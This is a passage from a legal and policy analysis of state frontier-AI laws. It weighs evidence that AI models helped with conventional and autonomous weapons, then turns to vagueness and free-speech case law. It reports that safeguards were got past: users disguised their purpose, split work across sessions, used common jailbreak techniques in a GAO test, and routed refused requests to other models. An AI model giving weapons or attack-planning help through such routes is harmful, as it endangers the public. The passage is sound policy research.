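This is closer to evidence of uplift than anything in the American cases, because the fighters described a tool they relied on repeatedly and thought useful. But they were recalling events from a year or more earlier, and there was no similar group without chatbots to compare them with. Boko Haram had also been making bombs for more than a decade. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Juelich acknowledges the study's limitations and thinks AI's uplift today may be limited to attack planning and troubleshooting.

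Published manuals cover troubleshooting worse than any other part of the work, so that limit is less reassuring than it sounds. Help with planning raises a drafting problem, because the CBRN provision of the state laws covers assistance in the "creation or release" of a weapon, and advice on when and where to attack is arguably neither.

Other analysts expect less change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will rely on widely available tools and use them opportunistically, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It also repeats a complaint that many claims about AI and terrorism rest on worst-case speculation rather than demonstrated use. The Nigerian interviews are partial evidence against that complaint, but they are consistent with the prediction, since a group that plans faster and repairs its devices more quickly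 is an example of cumulative change.

### Engineers with a model for a colleague

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes six cases in which people used Claude for work connected with conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four cases, the actors developed weapons or the software for them. The other two involved procurement and intelligence collection.

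The Yemeni case progressed the furthest. A cell in the north of the country was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and another family of missiles. It used Claude in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests, but the cell disguised its purpose and split the work across sessions. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon.

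In the most advanced Russian case, what looked like a small freelance team set out to build a swarm of explosive drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. Claude wrote and tested much of the software. The team ran simulations and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the team ever flew the swarm.

One of the Chinese actors drafted a specification for an anti-torpedo system and a proposal of more than 200 pages. Another built software for planning attacks on air defences, then changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

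These cases are better evidence than the police files that AI made a real contribution, because Anthropic could see what its model had produced. The developers of these weapons already had expertise and access to hardware, so Claude saved them labour and time rather than enabling amateurs to build missiles. A state legislator is more likely to have in mind a bombing in an American city than a foreign weapons programme, but the statutory definition does not distinguish between them. A missile that hit a crowded building would pass the threshold wherever the building was.

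Anthropic chose which cases to publish and calls them its most notable and novel, so they are not a sample of typical misuse. The company also has policy aims, including keeping advanced chips from China. But the report describes failures of Anthropic's own safeguards, and the company had no obvious commercial reason to invent them.

### What the tests measured

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran the test most relevant to the station bombing. In spring 2026, its staff tried to obtain attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that two platforms gave information for building and detonating a vehicle bomb designed to cause mass casualties. The other two gave information for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours.

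Every platform's safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past all of them with common techniques. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including, according to ABC News, the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. The bombing plans named a hotel garage and a convention centre, with dates around public events, and both included advice on avoiding the police. The four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the test.

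GAO concluded that the information was not new but the platforms had assembled it into viable plans in hours rather than weeks or months. A company relying on the exclusion for public information could cite the first finding. A regulator could answer that no website offers a plan for a particular building on a particular date.

The test shows that the safeguards could fail, but it gives little evidence of how often, because the investigators ran it only once on each platform. They also had no second team doing the same job with only a search engine, so the saving of weeks or months was judged rather than measured. No one built the bomb.

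Tech Against Terrorism tested more models in less depth. ICCT reports that Tech Against Terrorism gave 27 models terrorism-related prompts and judged that a third of the models gave answers that would help terrorists. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed. Both figures could be right if a model could fail without giving useful help, but they suggest quite different levels of danger. Neither figure measures how much a model adds to what a user could find elsewhere.

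Anthropic's tests of drone software produced the most detailed numbers. For *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the company asked five models to write flight software for a simulated quadcopter. A model received a written brief, flew its code and used the results to try again, usually for 12 flights. Four of the models were Anthropic's. The fifth was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weights model, which anyone can download.

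| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, easily visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit the vehicle, average of all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop a load within 5 metres of a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Missed most |
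| The same with a weaving target and gusts of wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

The models did even worse when the simulation interfered with satellite navigation. Opus 5 reached its destination on about a third of flights when the signal dropped out, and no model succeeded against the hardest form of deception.

Opus 5 did best on most of these tasks, ahead of the Mythos models, although they beat it at working out where photographs were taken. A developer therefore cannot safely assume that its most capable model overall is also its most capable at weapons work, or that tests in one field will reveal the danger in another. This is a practical argument for naming conventional weapons in the law, because a company that tests only for the dangers the law lists could miss a jump in ability in other areas.

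Anthropic says it did not measure uplift. No human engineers attempted the same tasks, and the drones were simulated. The graphics were cruder than a real scene, which made some tasks easier and some harder. Anthropic regards the scores as a lower bound because the models worked alone, without the internet or a human partner. But software is only part of a weapon, and the company expects materials and manufacturing to remain a constraint for now. Hitting one vehicle with a quadcopter would also cause far fewer than 50 casualties, unless the attacker flew many quadcopters or picked a target that explodes or burns.

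### How the evidence compares with that on biological weapons

Researchers have used better methods to study AI help with biological weapons than with conventional ones. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 100 participants, half biology experts and half students. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4 for tasks related to creating a biological threat. The GPT-4 groups did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a smaller trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%.

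Both trials assessed written plans, so they did not show whether participants could build a working weapon. But they had comparison groups and could therefore estimate uplift, which the GAO and drone tests could not. No published trial of the same design seems to exist for explosives, firearms or drones, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could give two groups a planning task, let only one group use a model, and have bomb technicians mark the answers in confidence.

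Hostile use of AI is better documented for conventional weapons than for biology, although biology has the better experiments. Anthropic's report describes six conventional cases and five biological ones. One of the conventional cases involved a cell that launched a rocket. The biological cases involved working scientists, and the company does not assert that they intended harm. In one of them, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu got mostly clerical help because safeguards had limited the researcher to weaker models.

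The seven kinds of misuse that the report covers include conventional weapons but not nuclear or radiological weapons, which are on the statutory list. Legislators would have trouble defending the present list if they chose weapons strictly by evidence of AI misuse. They might still defend including nuclear weapons on grounds of severity, since a single one could destroy a city.

### Company rules and safety frameworks

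Companies already forbid much of what a named-weapons clause would require them to assess. Anthropic's usage policy bans the design and development of weapons, including firearms, missiles, armed drones and bombs. The company recently added *classifiers*, programs that screen conversations, to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and other weapons. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 bans the development, procurement or use of weapons, explicitly including conventional ones. These rules bind ordinary customers. Companies decide separately what governments may do, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is partly about that.

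Unlike usage policies, which restrict what customers may do, safety frameworks list the dangers a company measures before it releases a model. Conventional weapons have mostly been missing from these frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and lists nuclear and radiological dangers for further research. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. Neither has a category for explosives or drones. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

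The state laws reinforce this division, because a company can leave conventional weapons to its trust-and-safety staff, whose work is not subject to comparable disclosure requirements. Anthropic has already built and run a set of tests, which suggests that the extra assessment would be manageable for a large developer. Opponents can respond that Anthropic published the results without a law requiring it. But that was one company's choice, and it could stop whenever publication became inconvenient.

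### Weapons that run on small models

The footnote in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis points to the main technical objection to naming autonomous weapons in the laws, which is that most of these weapons use narrow guidance software that the laws do not cover. For example, a drone that follows a vehicle over the last few hundred metres of its flight uses vision software compact enough to run on a small onboard computer. Training such software almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

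The objection fails in the case of the Russian drone team. The team planned to equip its swarm with a small language model and a vision system trained on combat footage. Neither was likely to be a frontier model, but the team used Claude to write the software around them. The test in the state laws is whether a frontier model materially contributes to the harm, so the size of the model inside the weapon does not matter if a frontier model helped to build it. A clause about assistance could cover that help without covering the finished drone.

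The same distinction applies to planning. One platform in the GAO test suggested a drone attack on the grid. The user would presumably have bought an ordinary drone, and that drone's software would not affect the AI developer's duties. None of these incidents or tests involved a frontier model steering a real armed drone, so for now the case for naming autonomous weapons in these laws rests on AI help with design and planning.

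The computing threshold can also exclude help from older models. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Much of what Boko Haram's members described in 2024 probably involved models below the threshold, so the state laws would not have covered it even with a longer list of weapons. Some of the Claude models in Anthropic's cases may also fall below the threshold, since the cases involved the small Haiku models as well as Sonnet and Opus.

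The drone tests still offer some support for the threshold. The strongest models wrote far better guidance software than Sonnet 5, which could do little beyond the simplest tasks. If dangerous ability at weapons engineering appears first in the largest models, a law that covers only those models will at least provide early warning. That warning may be brief, because Kimi K3 was close behind the strongest models on dropping a load onto a slowly moving target, and a user who has downloaded a model can keep it whatever its developer later decides.

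Users can also move between models. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a reseller automatically sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. The Chinese actor who planned attacks on air defences ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic banned the Yemeni cell but had evidence that the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. Stricter duties on the largest developers would therefore push some of this work elsewhere without stopping it, though the users would get less help if the alternatives were worse.

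## Court decisions on vague laws

A legislature persuaded by this evidence would still have to write its new clause clearly enough to survive a court challenge. Under the *void for vagueness* rule, judges strike down a law that is too unclear to give fair notice or to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Trade groups called SB 1047 vague when lobbying in 2024, but a constitutional challenge requires a stronger argument. Under current case law, a comparable-severity clause would probably survive if the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion applied to it, and would be at real risk if they did not. A clause that named conventional weapons would be even safer.

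### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The rule against vague laws comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. A law is unconstitutionally vague if it fails either of two tests. It fails the fair-notice test if a person of ordinary intelligence cannot work out what it prohibits, and the arbitrary-enforcement test if it gives officials and juries so little guidance that they make policy case by case.

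Judges apply these tests less strictly to ordinary business regulation. The main authority is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Village of Hoffman Estates et al. v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982). A village in Illinois required shops to buy a $150 licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called the Flipside sued before the village had enforced the rule, and the Court ruled against the shop without dissent.

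The Court gave several reasons for leniency. Economic rules often have a narrow subject. Businesses plan ahead, can be expected to read the relevant law, and can often ask an agency what it means. An imprecise law also does less damage when its penalties are civil rather than criminal. A requirement that the offender acted knowingly can also protect people who break a rule by accident.

The village's guidelines listed "roach clips" without explaining the term. The Court thought the term was clear enough because anyone in the trade knew that a roach clip holds the end of a marijuana cigarette. It added that if a state court read the ordinance to cover every pipe, a seller of corncob pipes could object that the law was too broad, but not that it was vague.

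State frontier AI laws fit this description fairly well. Their main penalties are civil, are sought by state attorneys general, and apply to large developers with plenty of lawyers. But the Court also said that a stricter test should apply where a law threatens free speech, and the AI laws require companies to publish documents and forbid some statements, so a challenger would ask for the stricter test. Rice's law review article *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes the varying standard as a way to identify the contexts where precise drafting is essential.

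### Johnson and the imagined crime

The Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015) looks like the strongest precedent against a comparable-severity clause, because it struck down a general clause at the end of a list. Under federal law, a felon who possessed a gun faced up to 10 years in prison, but at least 15 if he had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The definition named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

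One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and the government argued that the general words covered it. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six justices, held that the clause was too vague to support the longer sentence.

Scalia's reasoning began with the *categorical approach*, a method that earlier cases had established. A judge had to picture the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how dangerous that was, without considering what the defendant had actually done. Nobody knew how to do this reliably. In an earlier case about attempted burglary, the majority imagined a homeowner chasing the burglar and a violent encounter following, while Scalia, dissenting, imagined someone shouting from a window and the burglar running away.

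The clause also left unclear how much risk was enough. Judges had to infer the standard from the four listed crimes, which vary widely in how dangerous they are. A burglar may enter an empty house by day or an occupied one by night, and an extortionist may threaten violence or only embarrassment. Scalia repeated a comparison from one of his earlier dissents, that the phrase "shades of red" is clear alone but confusing after a list that runs from fire-engine red to navy blue.

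Each of these uncertainties might have been tolerable alone, but together they left judges guessing at what the law covered. The Court itself had used several tests across four earlier cases: it had compared a crime with the most similar crime on the list, consulted statistics, appealed to common sense, and asked whether the crime was "purposeful, violent, and aggressive". Lower courts disagreed even about which facts to consider.

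The Court rejected the argument that the clause was constitutional because a few cases clearly fell under it. In 1921 it had struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would plainly have broken it. The rejection of that argument weakened the statement in *Hoffman Estates* that, at least where no protected right is involved, a challenger must show that a law is vague in all its applications. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, accused the majority of "transforming vagueness doctrine", as Rory Little reported on SCOTUSblog.

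But Scalia wrote in *Johnson* that the Court did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. The Court objected to applying that standard to an imaginary crime.

### Dimaya and Davis

In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court applied the same reasoning to deportation. Immigration law allowed the government to deport a non-citizen for a "crime of violence", which included any felony that by its nature involved a substantial risk of physical force. The Court struck down this clause even though it did not follow a list of crimes. A clause that requires judges to imagine the typical crime can therefore be too vague even without a confusing list.

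The government argued for a looser vagueness test because deportation is a civil matter. UC Davis School of Law's *Opinion analysis* explains that four justices refused because deportation is such a severe penalty. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, thought strict review should also extend to civil laws outside deportation, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group. No majority adopted that view, but a company facing a multimillion-dollar penalty would cite it.

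*United States v. Davis* (2019) concerned a law that imposed longer sentences for using a gun during a crime of violence, a term it defined in a way similar to the law in *Dimaya*. The government asked the Court to save the definition by letting juries consider what the defendant had actually done. The majority accepted that this would cure the vagueness, but found that the wording did not permit it. Gorsuch's majority opinion confirms that the main defect in all three laws was their reliance on an imagined ordinary case.

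### The Ninth Circuit on children's well-being

A more recent decision is a closer comparison than the three sentencing and deportation cases because it concerns a civil law about technology. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (March 12, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit considered California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had challenged the act before it took effect.

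The court kept two kinds of restrictions on hold because they were probably too vague. The first covered children's personal information. A company could not use it in a way that it knew, or had "reason to know", was "materially detrimental" to a child's "physical health, mental health, or well-being". Some other uses were allowed only if the company could show a compelling reason that they were in the "best interests of children". The second covered *dark patterns*, designs that undermine users' choices, and also relied on material detriment.

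California offered clear examples of harm, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. The Ninth Circuit called these examples extreme and asked whether sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings would also count, which the act did not specify. The court also noted that a company with millions of young users might be liable for the reaction of any one of them.

The panel also rejected California's argument that family courts use "best interests" every day, because a family court judges one child on detailed evidence, while a company would have to decide in advance for every child who might use its service. The words "reason to know" did not make the act clearer either, because a company cannot know that it is causing a harm if nobody can tell what the harm is. The act did define "dark pattern", but that definition did not help a company tell one harm from another.

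The act's penalties were civil, at up to $7,500 per affected child, so civil enforcement does not guarantee a lenient result. But the court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it decided only who was likely to win. The ruling binds federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois.

In 2025, the same appeals court had rejected a vagueness challenge to a different California law, on personalised social media feeds for minors. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on that case, also called *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, notes that the trial judge had found that the law gave sufficient notice of what it prohibited. Not all of California's technology laws fail vagueness challenges, and the 2026 decision depended heavily on how broadly "well-being" can be read.

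### SB 1047's clause compared

The table compares SB 1047's clause on unlisted harms "of comparable severity" with the clauses the courts rejected, and with the same wording made subject to the thresholds in current state laws.

| | Clause in *Johnson* | Terms in the 2026 *NetChoice* case | SB 1047's clause | The same clause under the present thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has to be measured | Risk of injury | Detriment to a child | Severity of harm | Severity of harm |
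| Benchmark | Four crimes of uneven danger | None | Mass casualties, with no number, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Basis for the judgment | An imagined ordinary crime | The effect on any one child | Forecasts before release, facts after an incident | Forecasts before release, facts after an incident |
| Consequence | At least 15 years in prison | Up to $7,500 per child | Civil penalties | Civil penalties of up to $1 million or $3 million per violation |

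The numerical thresholds are the best argument for the clause. A developer can compare 60 deaths with 50, whereas judges had no similar way to compare drunk driving with extortion. SB 1047's benchmarks were looser, and it would have been hard to say whether a disaster with 15 deaths and $300 million of damage met them. That disaster would clearly fall below the present thresholds.

SB 1047 also specified that an unlisted harm had to resemble the listed ones in severity. Before *Johnson*, the justices had argued for years over whether an unlisted crime had to resemble the listed ones only in degree of risk or also in kind.

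If the present thresholds applied, the clause would be very broad, but breadth is a different defect from vagueness. Like the corncob-pipe seller, a developer could complain that it had to consider too many dangers, from bombs to dam failures, but it would have more trouble arguing that it didn't know which outcomes counted.

The weak point is that a developer must predict, before releasing a model, what unknown people might do with it, how the attack would unfold and how many would be hurt. That resembles predicting whether the homeowner would chase the burglar. Justice Clarence Thomas (2015), in a separate opinion in *Johnson v. United States*, traces the modern doctrine to a 1914 case about Kentucky's antitrust laws, which penalised combinations that fixed prices above or below an article's "real value". The Court struck those laws down because companies had no knowable standard to follow.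 Scalia quoted the same 1914 decision in *Johnson* for its contrast between actual facts and "an imaginary condition".

The comparison is imperfect, though, because a sentencing judge had to identify one "ordinary" attempted burglary among thousands of different ones, with no way to check the answer. A developer assesses a particular model that it can test, and looks for foreseeable and material risks rather than a typical case. Engineers and insurers regularly make forecasts of this kind. The present laws already require them for nerve agents and cyberattacks, so if prediction alone made a law void, the existing definition would be void too. A general clause would, however, require developers to consider more kinds of events, because it would not limit which ones count.

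History also favours the states. Thomas notes that courts often struck down economic rules as vague in the early twentieth century, but successful challenges to commercial regulation later became rare. In 1952, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring drivers carrying dangerous chemicals to avoid crowded places "so far as practicable". That phrase is no more precise than "comparable severity", and breaking the rule carried criminal penalties.

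Losing a challenge might do a state little harm. In *Johnson*, the four listed crimes remained in force after the Court struck down the general clause. A California court can remove an invalid provision if the rest of the law is grammatically and functionally separable from it and the legislature would have wanted to keep the rest. A comparable-severity clause written as a separate item would probably meet that test, since legislators have already passed the definition without it. Uncertainty during the litigation would be a larger problem, because developers would not know whether to test for the additional harms.

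### Would a bombing be similar enough?

Courts might read even a clear general clause more narrowly than legislators intended. They often presume that general words after a list cover only things of the same kind as those listed, a canon called *ejusdem generis*. In *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001), for example, the Supreme Court held that an exemption for seamen, railroad employees and any other class of workers engaged in commerce covered only transport workers.

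Courts have long read penal laws narrowly for a related reason. Thomas repeats an example from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. An English statute imposed death for stealing "sheep, or other cattle", but judges applied it only to sheep because they considered "other cattle" too loose to justify a hanging.

A developer could use the canon to argue that the general clause does not cover the station bombing, the hypothetical attack in which a model helps a man kill 60 people. On this argument, the legislature listed four kinds of weapon and left out conventional weapons, the most familiar kind. It would have had little reason to list only those four if the general clause covered conventional weapons too. The developer could add that the listed dangers have more in common than severity, since each involves either unusual expertise or a machine acting with little supervision.

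This argument should probably fail against SB 1047's wording. Courts use the canon to find a common feature when the legislature has not stated one, and here the legislature stated it. No other feature fits the list well, because it includes nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by an unsupervised model. The "unusual expertise" theory, for example, doesn't explain why stabbings by an unsupervised model would count if enough people died. In *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), the Supreme Court declined to apply the canon partly because the listed items had no relevant feature in common. The list of weapons would still have a purpose if the law also covered other harms of comparable severity, because it shows developers where to look first and sets the standard of severity.

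A judge who disliked an open-ended clause could still narrow it by adding a requirement. In one of the cases leading up to *Johnson*, the statute referred only to a degree of risk, but the Court required other crimes to resemble the listed ones "in kind as well as in degree". It therefore excluded drunk driving, although drunk driving kills far more people than extortion, which was a listed crime. The justices later criticised this test as an addition to the text.

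The argument would be a little stronger if a legislature added the clause to the present statutes. They cover only "expert-level" help with CBRN weapons, and that limit would have little effect if a general clause covered any help with any weapon. A court might therefore conclude that the weapons provision was complete and that the clause was meant for other dangers. The bombing would then fall outside the law again, even though the legislature thought it had covered it.

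### What unclear scope would mean for each duty

The effect of an unclear clause depends on what the law requires developers to do. SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care against critical harms, so a developer that misread the law's scope could have failed to prevent a harm it covered. Under the present laws, the same mistake would usually lead to a faulty disclosure.

A developer has the most latitude when it describes its approach in its published framework. If it is unsure whether the clause covers arson or food contamination, it can explain how it reads the clause and which dangers it has examined. Its duty to follow the framework is also fairly clear, because it wrote the document. But an attorney general who reads the clause more broadly could call the framework incomplete and seek a penalty of up to $1 million, and the developer would have had to decide what the clause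 covers before any harm occurred.

A developer deciding whether to report an incident would be judging a real event, and *Johnson* did not cast doubt on laws that call for that kind of judgment. Suppose someone uses a model's advice to contaminate a reservoir, and 30 people die while thousands are briefly ill. Under the present thresholds, the developer has to find out how many of the illnesses were serious injuries. With no threshold, it would have to decide whether the event was as grave as a nerve-agent attack. In New York and Illinois, it would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable incident had occurred. A cautious company would send the report anyway, since an unnecessary report is a small burden compared with the penalty for failing to file a required one.

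Even after a disaster, the facts may not settle whether the law covers the harm. The harm must result from a catastrophic risk, and the definition includes only foreseeable risks. A developer might admit that a disaster happened but deny that anyone could have foreseen it. That dispute is possible under the present laws, but a clause with no list would lead to more such disputes, because it is meant to cover the strangest disasters, which are the hardest to foresee.

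The duty to avoid false statements is the most vulnerable of the three because its scope is unclear and it restricts speech. Suppose a company tests a model for biological and cyber dangers and announces that it poses no catastrophic risk. If "catastrophic risk" also covers help with truck bombs, the statement may be false even though the test results were accurate. The company could avoid the problem by naming the dangers it tested for, which would also be more informative.

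The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect a company that misread a difficult clause, because it excuses honest, reasonable mistakes, arguably including mistakes about what the law covers. The Ninth Circuit gave little weight to "reason to know" in the children's case, but those words made companies liable for what they should have realised, whereas a good-faith exemption limits liability.

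One misreading of the law could breach more than one duty. If a state treated an incomplete framework and a misleading statement as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $2 million in California and $4 million in New York or Illinois, where later violations cost up to $3 million each. These penalties are small for companies with revenue above $500 million, so the comparison with 15 years in prison or deportation is weak, but they are large enough for a developer to sue over.

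### "Conventional weapon" and "autonomous weapon"

A clause that names weapons would avoid the problem of comparing harms, but "conventional weapon" could itself be unclear if the legislature left it undefined. Missiles, artillery shells and bombs clearly qualify under the usual military meaning. A court following *Hoffman Estates*, which accepted "roach clip", would probably accept the term because a company could easily find out what it means. The analogy is imperfect because AI developers are not in the arms trade. The present statutes also leave "chemical weapon" and the other listed terms to their usual meanings.

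Adding conventional weapons would remove one existing uncertainty. If an attacker blew up a tank of chlorine, lawyers could argue over whether he used a chemical weapon or a conventional explosive. If the law listed both, courts wouldn't have to decide which one he used.

The harder cases involve objects that people do not usually call weapons. In 2016 a man killed 86 people in Nice by driving a lorry into a crowd. A model might help someone plan a similar attack, or an arson attack with petrol. It is unclear, even from dictionary definitions, whether a lorry or a can of petrol becomes a "conventional weapon" when someone uses it to kill. But the casualty threshold would keep most such disputes out of court, since few household objects can kill or seriously injure more than 50 people at once. Uncertainty about such borderline cases does not normally make a business regulation void.

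The meaning of "autonomous weapon" is less settled. The US Defense Department's definition depends on whether an operator has to intervene after activating the system, but governments have discussed the subject at the United Nations for years without agreeing on a binding definition. A naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might count, and a landmine might too under some interpretations. An armed drone that finds a target and waits for a person to approve the strike probably would not count, but it might if the operator had only a few seconds to object.

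This matters less if the legislature also names conventional weapons. Nearly every autonomous weapon is also a conventional one, so a developer would rarely need to decide whether a weapon was autonomous. If the legislature named only autonomous weapons, whether the law applied would depend on that question. A company whose model had helped write a drone's guidance software would then have to know how the finished weapon divided decisions between the software and its operator, which the company might have no way to find out.

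## Challenges based on free speech and interstate commerce

Even a clear clause can violate the First Amendment, which limits a state's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The frontier AI laws work mainly by making companies write and publish documents, so compelled speech is a likely ground for a lawsuit against them. Adding bombs and missiles to the list of weapons would change the legal position only slightly, but adding ordinary firearms or a comparable-severity clause would give challengers better arguments. Objections based on interstate commerce are weak against either proposal.

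### When a state can compel a company to speak

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for laws of this kind.

| Test | What it applies to | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate the content of speech | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |
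| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Compelled commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

The test a court applies often decides the case. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* review, named for a 1985 Supreme Court case about required fee disclosures in lawyers' advertisements.

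Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that proposes a sale, and courts disagree about how much further the category extends. They also disagree about what makes a fact "uncontroversial". In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, the easiest test for a state to pass, to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because the notices concerned abortion. Scientific disputes can also rule out that test. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

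This could matter for explosives, since experts disagree about how much help AI gives beyond published manuals. The frontier AI laws are easier to defend than the cancer warnings in one respect, because companies write their own findings instead of printing the state's.

### Six categories of content

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned AB 587, a California law for social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Twice a year, each company had to send the Attorney General a report on its terms of service and moderation of posts. It had to state whether and how its terms defined six categories of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference, and the distribution of controlled substances. It also had to describe its policies on each category and report how many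 posts it had flagged and acted on. The penalty was up to $15,000 per violation per day.

X Corp., the owner of X (formerly Twitter), sued. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law, reasoning that companies only had to describe their existing policies. The appeals court reversed that decision in September 2024. It held that the reports on the six categories were not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements, did not merely propose a sale, and the company had no economic reason to write them. The reports would also reveal a company's opinions on fiercely contested questions, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation.

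The court therefore applied strict scrutiny. California did not argue that the law could survive that test, and the court found the law broader than necessary. For example, the state could have required a company to say whether it moderated a category without making it define the category.

California mainly argued that AB 587 only required transparency and did not force anyone to adopt a policy. The judges replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" On this reasoning, a duty to describe existing rules can compel an opinion if the rules express one. But the court did not decide whether a state may require companies to describe their enforcement methods without mentioning particular kinds of content. X Corp. also had not appealed over the duty to post terms of service. In a 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce the provisions on the six categories.

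### Reports on risks to children

Less than three weeks before *X Corp.*, the same three judges had first ruled in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the challenge to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act that returned to them in 2026. The act required a business to write a risk report before offering any online product that children were likely to use. The business had to consider eight factors, including whether the design could expose children to harmful content, and prepare a plan, with a timetable, to reduce the risks it found. The Ninth Circuit held that the requirement compelled speech by making businesses "opine on potential harm to children".

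The judges applied strict scrutiny here too. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, quotes their objection that the requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". They reasoned that a business could not assess children's exposure to harmful material without first deciding what was harmful. According to Byte Back (2024), they also thought California could easily have used less restrictive means.

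This ruling is a more serious precedent for the AI laws than *X Corp.*, because SB 53, like the children's law, combines a risk assessment before release with a plan to reduce the risk. But the children's law made companies judge other people's posts, while much of SB 53 concerns events that are not speech, such as the theft of model weights or a cyberattack by an unsupervised model.

Advice on building a bomb consists of words, and a developer would usually reduce the risk of its model giving such advice by training it to refuse. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage of the case, to hold that they are. The existing CBRN provision raises the same question, so adding bombs to the law would not introduce it.

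California could also cite a stronger interest than it had in either 2024 case. Few state interests are more compelling than preventing mass deaths, so a frontier AI law might survive even strict scrutiny if its duties were narrow enough.

### Test results and opinions

Before the governor signed Illinois's SB 315, the law firm Akerman wrote that it expected the bill's disclosures to look more like facts than opinions. Developers would report which procedures they had adopted, what auditors had found and which incidents had occurred. The firm contrasted this with AB 587 and noted that nobody seems to dispute the importance of a policy on the dangers the bill lists. The same would probably be true of a policy on truck bombs.

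The present laws do require developers to state some opinions. A developer must say how capable a model would have to be for the developer to consider it a catastrophic risk, and two competent companies could give different answers. A named-weapons clause would extend that requirement to one more subject without changing the kind of statement required.

Suppose a developer gives its model 200 requests for help with a vehicle bomb, has bomb technicians grade the answers, and reports that 12 contained serious help. Although the technicians use judgment, the figure describes how a product performed in a test that others could repeat. If the developer adds that the model poses no material risk of a bombing, it is giving an opinion. A state could reduce its legal exposure by requiring developers to report the figure but leaving the conclusion optional, which fits Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice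 to ask for facts rather than judgments.

A comparable-severity clause makes that harder because the company has to form an opinion before it can choose a test. Without a numerical threshold, it would have to judge which harms were as grave as a nerve-agent attack, which no experiment could settle. Even with the present threshold, it would have to decide which of many possible disasters were foreseeable enough to mention.

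Some of those disasters would be political, so a developer might have to say whether its model's answers about an election could foreseeably set off a riot that injured more than 50 people. Unlike a report about bombs or missiles, such a report would largely overlap with AB 587's categories of extremism and misinformation, which would make *X Corp.* a close precedent.

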